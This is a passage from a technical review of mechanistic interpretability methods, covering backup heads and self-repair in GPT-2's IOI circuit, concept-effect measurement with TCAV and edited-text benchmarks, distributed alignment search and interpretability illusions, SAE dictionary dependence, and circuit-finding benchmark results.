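Gong and colleagues prove that no method restricted to the intact model can always identify backup heads. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so any score based on those measurements would be the same for both. They also prove that the change in a head's effect after other heads are removed equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads. With three name movers removed, the sum covers three pairs, three triples and one set of four, each including the head being tested. The method computes this sum without measuring each interaction separately, using 284 forward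 passes for 141 candidate heads.

Conditional co-ablation separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads better than single ablation or gradient methods on the intact model. Its AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient method and 0.603 for single ablation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5.

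The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the labels come from much the same experiment. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by knocking out the name movers and looking for heads that then had a noticeable effect. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, AUC can also be high even when false positives rank near the top of the list, and the average precision was 0.557.

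Gong and colleagues ran two further tests that don't rely on the labels in the same way. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is disturbed. They then removed the name movers again but held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result either.

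The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 further cases, heads with higher scores tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The researcher also has to identify the primary heads in advance, so the method completes a circuit that is already partly known.

### Repair as a fixed opposing gain

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on. They propose that the apparent compensators already oppose the removed unit in the intact model, as N opposes P, and that removing the unit only releases this opposition.

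An ordinary ablation cannot settle the question because it tests a single point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements in matched pairs, and found one or two neurons in each model, the core, that accounted for just over half of the difference between its verdicts. They then set the core to different doses, λ. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the right verdict. Their law is

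E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is the contribution at the midpoint and γ_r is a fixed gain. If γ_r is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and if it is positive, the unit is a relay that passes the core's signal on.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own_r is −0.33 on true statements and γ_r is −0.73. Its contribution rises linearly from −1.06 at the normal dose, through −0.33 at the midpoint, to +0.40 at full reversal. An ablation study would show the neuron becoming more helpful as the core failed, and a researcher might call it a backup, even though the same linear relationship holds throughout.

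Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two held-out doses. Gains also tended to be larger in magnitude for units that the model's weights connected more closely to the core.

The dose scale also shows why different ablation methods give different results. Suppose the core has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's dose of −1. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but on single pairs it reached doses as large as 5.1.

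On the IOI task, Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had measured many of the same heads with all three name movers either intact or ablated. The table compares their effects with the fitted gains.

| Head | TIE, name movers intact | TIE, name movers ablated | Gain γ |
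|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.084 |
| L11H9 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 (backup) | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.018 |
| L10H6 (backup) | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.012 |
| L10H1 (backup) | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.004 |

The three heads that change most after ablation also have the largest gains. L10H7 responds most strongly by far: it normally works against the right answer, and it stops doing so. Some heads that researchers call backups hardly respond.

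This is good evidence that much of the repair in the best-known example comes from releasing opposition that was already there. The evidence for a general law is weaker, because it comes from one verdict task and ten heads in one circuit, and it holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The held-out doses lay between fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have predicted them, and a quadratic did so with about a sixth of the line's error. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, which may have made counterweights easier to find. They accept that their results don't rule out that a unit with almost no gain in the intact model could switch on after an ablation.

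A fixed gain also cannot explain L9H9's INT of −2.281, because a gain that is the same on both prompts gives an INT of zero. Either the gain changes with the prompt, or L9H9 has other partners that respond nonlinearly.

Conditional co-ablation and the dose law identify partly different sets of heads. A counterweight, a head that opposes the answer, may do so strongly at first but stop once the primary heads are ablated. Its effect is then smaller, so its co-ablation score is negative and it ranks lower as a backup. Explaining why a model still performs well after an ablation therefore requires looking for heads that stopped opposing the answer as well as heads that began to support it.

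### Softmax redistribution

Repair can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher removes both tokens' scores.

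Gradients miss these scores too. Let aⱼ be the attention score of token j, sⱼ its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the slope of the output score with respect to that weight. The chain rule gives

slope with respect to aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

If all tokens with large weights carry the same information, their g values are equal and their terms vanish. The remaining terms involve tokens with tiny weights, and Edin and colleagues prove that if those weights are all below a threshold ε, the slope is at most proportional to ε. Raising one token's score increases its own weight but takes the same amount of weight from tokens that carry the same information, so the gain and the loss cancel.

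Unlike in attention saturation, the gradient is right about single patches here, because removing either score alone has no effect. Edin and colleagues compare this to Pearl's firing squad example, in which either of two soldiers' shots would have killed the prisoner, so testing the shots one at a time makes both soldiers seem innocent. Their method, GIM, therefore modifies the backward pass in three ways to try to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together.

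- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. If three tokens have attention scores of 6, 6 and 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024 at GIM's temperature of 2. That token carries different information, so the slope no longer vanishes.
- It freezes the normalisation, so that the rescaling of other contributions does not count against a unit.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input.

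The halving is AttnLRP's equal-split rule, and it corrects for double counting. Suppose an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero would lower the product by 180. The slope with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. The estimate is too large because it counts the effect of X once through the query with the key fixed, and again through the key with the query fixed.

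Halving is exact only if the unit feeds both signals equally, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a single head may affect the query much more than the key. They also call their treatment of the softmax naive, because it assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores. Still, it tracked the joint effect of the two largest scores better than ordinary gradients. They found this kind of self-repair in every input they examined. GIM also did well on a benchmark for finding circuits. GIM's scores are better suited to finding units that matter as part of a group than to predicting the effect of patching one of them.

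### Removing or reporting the interaction

Each way of avoiding INT has a drawback. Ranking heads by PIE drops eight of the nine heads that detect repeated names. Choosing a closer contrast prompt makes INT small, but partly because it leaves out the same detection heads. Splitting the joint effect equally gives scores that add up to the total, but the individual scores don't match the result of any patching experiment. Searching all combinations would separate the interactions properly, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

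Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT instead, as epidemiologists do when a treatment works differently in different groups. This requires measuring both TIE and PIE, which takes only one more forward pass per unit than measuring one of them. Researchers would also have seen from INT that L9H9 was far from minor, despite its TIE of only 0.294.

The main objection to INT is that it is hard to interpret unless the circuit is already known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match its sign to the roles of heads in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had established those roles by ablating groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede that INT would mix many relationships in a model whose functions are spread over many units. Even in the IOI circuit, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have negative INT, which suggests redundancy, but their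 effects barely change when the name movers are removed.

Reporting both effects is better than reporting either alone, because a reader can then see whether a ranking depends on the direction of the patch. But a small INT does not show that a unit works independently. L11H2 has an INT of 0.002, yet its effect changes from −0.36 to 0.24 once the name movers are removed. When a conclusion depends on a unit being irrelevant or having no substitute, the researcher has to ablate the likely partners and remeasure the unit.

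## Whether a unit stands for the concept it is named after

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and one of its SAE latents is labelled "food quality". Setting the latent to zero lowers the predicted rating of a favourable review by half a star. This is the latent's effect on the output score, and it does not depend on the label. The latent may respond to praise of any kind, so the half star may not be the effect of food quality, although readers will probably interpret it that way.

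The effect of a concept is a different estimand from the effect of a latent, and measuring it requires changing the input. Let input 1 be the original review, and input 0 the same review rewritten so that the food was bad and nothing else changed. The concept's total effect is the difference between the two predicted ratings. Patching the latent between the two reviews gives the effect through that latent, as a TIE or a PIE depending on the direction. If the rewrite lowers the rating by 2 stars and noising the latent lowers it by only 0.1, the model responds to the food, but mostly through other units. This is ordinary activation patching, with the added requirement that the two inputs differ only in the concept.

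### Concept vectors and correlated concepts

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, uses examples to tie a concept to a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter for the output "zebra", a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
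2. Record the activations of one layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector, v.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the slope of the zebra logit along that direction, S = ∇Y · v.

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It does not depend on the size of the slope, so a tiny positive slope on every picture gives the maximum score of 1.0.

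Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors, but not a vector that has picked up a second concept, because a correlation in the example pictures is present in every run. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

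Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, built a case where this goes wrong. Each image contained one bar, and a network learned to say whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour anyway, and recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, compared with zero when colour and orientation were balanced in the data.

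Suppose, for example, that the activations have two coordinates, the first encoding orientation and the second colour, and that the output depends only on the first, with gradient (1, 0). A vector fitted to colour alone would be (0, 1), and the output's slope along it would be zero. But if most of the green examples are vertical, the fitted vector may tilt to (0.6, 0.8). The slope is then 0.6 on every image, which gives a score of 1.0 even though the output doesn't depend on colour.

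### Editing the concept in the input

Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the concept's effect directly. Their causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)]

where "do" means that the researcher sets the concept C instead of merely observing it. For the bars, this takes only a change of colour. For photographs, they trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but they warn that such a network can learn the same correlations and add cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. The definition also assumes that a concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other.

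People can edit text by hand. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change only the food, service, ambiance or noise, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Each text then received five other judgements, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the chosen aspect. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and those of a fine-tuned BERT model by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so the model gave service more weight than people did.

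Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing explanation methods predicted these changes. Most, including TCAV, did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used the direction of the edit and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV had neither. But someone who reads a TCAV score as a concept's effect doesn't have that information either.

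A successor, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), replaces the crowdworkers with an explicit causal model. *LIBERTy* covers interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. Equations with random noise generate the concept values, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a persona and a template. To make a matched text, the program keeps the noise, persona and template the same, changes one concept, recomputes the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text. GPT-4o's sampling temperature is zero, so sampling adds no randomness.

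The two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB changes one aspect of a text and keeps the others fixed. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, so LIBERTy measures a total effect that includes those changes. The choice of benchmark affects how explanation methods score. Having a language model rewrite the text beat matching methods on CEBaB but did worse on LIBERTy, where its average error was 0.55, against 0.34 for the best matching method (0 is perfect). Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard there. Even the best method ordered pairs of effects correctly only 74% of the time. ConceptSHAP, which combines TCAV vectors with Shapley values, correctly named one of the three most important concepts in each of two cases that Toker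 and colleagues list.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses edited questions to check whether the reasons a language model gives for its answers match the concepts that affect those answers.

These benchmarks provide the total effect of a concept, which is a reference for judging the size of any effect claimed to be mediated by a particular unit. None of them shows which unit represents the concept, and the matching methods that did best don't use the explained model's internals at all.

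Correlated concepts can also distort a mediation analysis if the prompts aren't matched. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) point out that some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a unit that responds to politics can look like a unit for toxicity. They statistically reweighted the prompts to remove the influence of topic in two models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with about 3 billion. Responsibility for toxic output then looked more evenly spread across the MLPs.

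The experiment is preliminary. It sorted prompts into only three topics, whose toxicity rates in one model ranged from 6.6% to 8.7%. It also did not test the result by switching any MLP off. The weighting works only if every combination of prompt and activation is possible, which is doubtful when the prompt determines the activation. Using matched prompts on the same topic would avoid the problem without weighting.

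### What activation statistics leave open

Researchers often find SAE latents for a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then steer with those latents or switch them off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that these activation statistics generally don't determine what the intervention will do.

Suppose that on every available prompt a layer's activations (h₁, h₂) have the form (x, 0). A model with output Y = h₁ and one with output Y = h₁ + 5h₂ then behave identically on all the data, so every correlation, average and probe coefficient is the same for both. But adding 1 to h₂ raises the second model's output by 5 and leaves the first model's unchanged. The response can be learned from the data only in directions in which natural activations vary. In experiments that compared at most eleven prompts at a time,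 almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because the samples were so small. A larger sample would cover more directions.

Their target quantity is the intervention's first-order effect,

α = E[Δ · ∇Y]

where Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations. This is attribution patching applied to a chosen edit. They compare it with ρ, the change that a linear probe predicts from the relation between a latent's activation and the output across prompts. The gap between the two has exactly three parts:

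ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term, called the Stein residual, arises because a probe fits one line across prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. For example, if Y = max(0, M − 1) and two prompts have M = 0 and M = 3, the outputs are 0 and 2, so the line through them has a slope of about 0.67. The gradients at the two prompts are 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

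The omitted-variable term arises when the latent varies together with something else. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 for each unit of steering, although the true effect is zero. A latent at a position the probe doesn't read produces the same kind of error.

The covariance term matters for ablation, where the size of the edit differs between prompts. Suppose a latent is 2 on one prompt, where the slope is 3, and 0 on another, where the slope is 0. Ablation changes the output by −6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, for an average of −3. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 1.5, gives only −1.5.

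Guo and colleagues tested four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE. For directions selected by a statistical ranking, the median first-order effect was 3% to 5% of the probe coefficient. When they switched off single latents and the output changed, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for every latent inactive there. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that probes do worse than guessing when they predict a change.

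Gradients also matched the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly, but this is nearly guaranteed because a gradient is the limit of such steps. At five times a latent's largest observed activation, most estimates were off by more than half the gradient's value.

In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top latent in the statistical ranking barely changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient had closely predicted both results.

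This is good evidence for choosing latents by gradient before editing them, but not evidence of what the latents mean, because neither the gradient nor the ablation uses their labels. The 23rd-ranked latent would have the same effect if its label were "languages", "holidays" or "countries in Asia". Guo and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, which they describe as a broader question.

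### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) connects meaning and intervention more closely. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses. In the IOI task, the algorithm might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then answer with the other name. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base prompt if the variable had its source value.
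2. Rotate the model's activation vectors into new coordinates.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source run to the base run, rotate back, and finish the forward pass.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the model gives the algorithm's answers. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For a single direction v of length 1, step 3 replaces the base activation b with b + ((s − b) · v)v, where s is the source activation.

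Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for name order in GPT-2. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an accuracy of 70%. Each head in that layer scored 0% on its own, and the two heads that earlier work had identified scored below 20% even together. A label such as "name order" may therefore fit a direction spread over many heads without fitting any single head.

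### The dormant pathway

Patching along a direction can change the output as intended without using the model's own mechanism. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but has no influence on the output, and a dormant direction, which could influence the output but hardly varies on natural inputs. A direction halfway between them differs between the prompts because of the first and can influence the output because of the second.

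Their toy network has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and only h₃ carries x to the output. Patching from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, raises h₁ from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run, even though h₃ stays at 1. This is a simple example of the off-distribution states that partial patches can create.

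Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find two directions for name order in GPT-2 small, one in the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work gave no reason to expect one, and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
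| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual direction kept most of its own. A patch along one direction is also equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact into layers that don't store it.

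Wu and colleagues object that these are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. Natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction may have a disconnected part. In the toy network, they split the direction of h₃, which is the correct one, in the same way. Patching x = 5 into x = 1 along h₃ gives 5, but patching along only the connected part gives 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

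That calculation depends on the length of the remaining part. The original code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the problem worse. In the toy network, rescaling removes the problem, and the patch gives 5 again. But the patch also gives 5 for the halfway direction, so the rescaled test can't be used to distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in a network with a single output. The example therefore doesn't prove Wu and colleagues' point, but it doesn't support the test either.

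Their other objections are stronger. They regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without any answer changing. For example, moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would reduce the logit difference by about 50%. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had also trained each direction on one pair of facts, which risks overfitting. Both groups found similar accuracies in the MLP and the residual stream, and Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both papers. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "illusion". A high score for a direction supports its label only if the effect also holds on new examples and fits what is known about the rest of the circuit.

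### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, permits any reversible map between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the restriction to linear maps, the method can match essentially any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

The proof assumes a countable set of inputs, hidden states that differ for every input, layers from which every output is reachable, and a network with enough structure for the algorithm's steps. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can work as a lookup table. It can link each combination of base and source activations to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm.

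Unlike the theorem, the experiments covered networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to map Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters onto an algorithm that checks the order of the names in IOI sentences. With a flexible map, accuracy on test prompts reached 100% for models with random weights, while with linear maps it came close to that only in the fully trained model. On a simpler task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they thought was because the map was still too small. The theorem establishes only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

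High accuracy means little unless the researcher limits the map and explains why. Restricting it to linear maps is reasonable, since many concepts seem to have linear representations, but this is an assumption about the model. A linear search can miss a concept that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Latents that change with the dictionary

Researchers using SAEs don't have to choose a concept in advance, but they still have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. When they inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others made it worse because they repeated what was already there. Of the 1,536 latents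 in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest.

Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A large SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that one is active. Training rewards having few active latents, so it favours the nine-latent solution. If blue adds 3 to the output score and square adds 2, the small dictionary has a "blue" latent with an effect of 3, while the large one has a "blue square" latent with an effect of 5 and no "blue" latent. Both results are accurate, but they suggest different explanations of how the model works.

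To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The breakdown is incomplete, since the parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, and the study covers two fairly small models. The results are still a good reason not to treat any one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts. The same doubt applies to the features in attribution graphs, which also come from a learned dictionary.

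### Testing a label

Testing the latent called "food quality" requires two kinds of matched edits. Rewriting only the description of the food should change the latent's activation, and rewriting only the description of the service should not. If the activation falls from 4 to 1 when the food gets worse and from 4 to 1.2 when the waiter gets ruder, "praise" is a better label. The edits should preserve the style, length and other details, which LIBERTy does by keeping the persona and template fixed.

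A unit can pass both tests and still have little effect on the output, so the researcher also has to patch the latent between the matched reviews and compare the result with the concept's total effect. The patch should be selective, meaning that swapping the latent's value between two reviews that differ only in service should leave the rating almost unchanged.

Searches need their own controls, because training can produce a direction that works for the wrong reason. For a concept vector, one control is a vector defined with random examples, as in TCAV. Another is a vector for each concept that tends to accompany the one under study. For DAS, repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from the map. If the copy scores nearly as high, the trained model's score is no evidence for the label. A direction should also be checked against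 the whole unit that contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the unit has none, a dormant pathway is one explanation to rule out.

Wording is the easiest thing for a search to exploit. Wu and colleagues ask for many training examples and a test set that doesn't overlap with them. Changing only the names in a sentence pattern is a weak way to make test examples different, since the direction may detect the pattern. CEBaB keeps all the rewrites of a review in the same data split, so no test review has a near copy in training. LIBERTy's interviews have ten ways of asking about each concept, so a researcher could fit a direction on seven and test it on the other three.

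For an SAE latent, the last check is to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of other sizes. If "food quality" splits into "seafood" and "desserts" in a larger dictionary, the researcher can patch both latents at once and check whether the effect remains. If it merges with "expensive restaurants" in a smaller one, the label reflected how one dictionary divided the activations, and the claim about food has to depend on the evidence from the edited reviews.

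## Tests that compare the methods

Any test of these methods depends on an assumption about what a score should measure. In the product network, gradient times activation would do better than conductance on a test that removes one unit at a time, while conductance would do better on a test of whether the scores add up to the output. Ablation is a fair standard if the goal is to predict the effects of ablations, but it can't show which method divides the output correctly.

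### Faithfulness scores

Most comparisons test whole circuits. A method ranks all the units or edges, the researcher keeps the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and everything outside it takes its value from the contrast run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with everything patched. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

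In the product network, a circuit containing only M produces an output of 2, so its faithfulness is 2/9. In the redundant network, the same circuit scores 1. Both figures equal M's PIE divided by the total effect, so units that can produce the behaviour on their own score higher on faithfulness. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a score called kill, which is measured by patching only the circuit. M's kill score is 8/9 in the product network and 0 in the redundant one, which corresponds to its TIE. Their net score is kill minus the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. If removing a circuit damages every task, its kill score is high but its net score is low.

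Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out units that push the model away from the right answer can outperform the full model, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD.

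Large circuits dominate both scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges take up only about 1% of the horizontal axis, yet these are the ones people have some hope of understanding.

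Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and give no credit for values above 1. In one of their examples, one ranking recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovers nothing until the circuit reaches about 1% of the model, after which its faithfulness rises above 1. The second ranking scores higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94), but the first scores higher on the logarithmic measure (0.76 against 0.59).

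### Planted circuits and held-out examples

Faithfulness is measured against the model's behaviour because nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a particular circuit for the IOI task, and measured how well each method separated that circuit's edges from the others. A method does well on this test if it finds the planted edges, however large or small the effect of ablating each one. But a planted circuit may be simpler than the ones that ordinary training produces, and compiled models have this problem to a greater degree because they contain so few interactions.

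Held-out examples show whether a circuit works beyond the prompts used to find it. The benchmark's private test set for IOI contains names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set. This penalises overfitting to particular words, but the task and the kind of contrast prompt stay the same. In a harder test, Arora and colleagues ranked the units of Llama-3.1-8B on one task and used the ranking on another. Rankings transferred well between subtraction, addition and a task about months, and the same two attention heads ranked high in all three.

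### The benchmark's rankings

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes the prompts, contrast prompts and scores so that researchers can compare methods directly. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues with those that Edin and colleagues reported for GIM. The planted-circuit column shows AUC, and the last column shows the average CPR over all tasks and models.

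| Method | CPR, IOI: GPT-2, Qwen | CMD, IOI: GPT-2, Qwen | Planted circuit | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25, 0.28 | 0.75, 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30, 1.21 | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.28 | not run on all |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.26 | 0.03, 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85, 1.63 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.71 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82, 1.63 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
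| UGS, a learned mask over edges | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.74 | not run on all |
| GIM | 2.24, 2.02 | similar to EAP-IG | not run | 2.13 |

Among the original entries, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall. GIM later scored much higher on CPR but about the same on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, where they ranked edges by absolute score.

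Attribution patching of whole heads and MLPs did much worse than attribution patching of edges. This is partly because the benchmark counts all of an included head's outgoing edges towards a circuit's size, so circuits made of whole heads and MLPs can't be as small.

A second track tests whether a method can locate a named variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. When the variable was a city's continent, DAS produced the expected answer in 75% of interventions on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Selecting individual coordinates of the activation vector gave 68%, and selecting SAE latents gave 64%. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a version of DAS with a nonlinear step during training reached 83%. They call for further checks, since a flexible enough map can find variables that the model doesn't use.

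### How an approximation can beat an exact patch

Exact edge patching measures the effect that EAP and EAP-IG approximate. But on IOI in Qwen, it scored worse than EAP-IG on both measures and worse than EAP on CMD, and on the planted circuit it did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons.

EAP-IG can find a more faithful circuit than exact patching, partly because the faithfulness test removes many edges together, while exact patching measures them one at a time. Suppose the redundant network had a third unit, C = x, and the output were Y = min(1, M + B) + 0.3C. In the clean run, Y is 1.3. Noising M or B alone changes nothing and noising C lowers the output by 0.3, so exact patching ranks C first. But a circuit with only C has a faithfulness of 0.3/1.3 = 0.23, while one with only M scores 1/1.3 = 0.77. EAP-IG doesn't measure single-unit effects exactly. It gives M and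 B about 0.5 each and C 0.3, so it ranks M and B above C and chooses the more faithful circuit.

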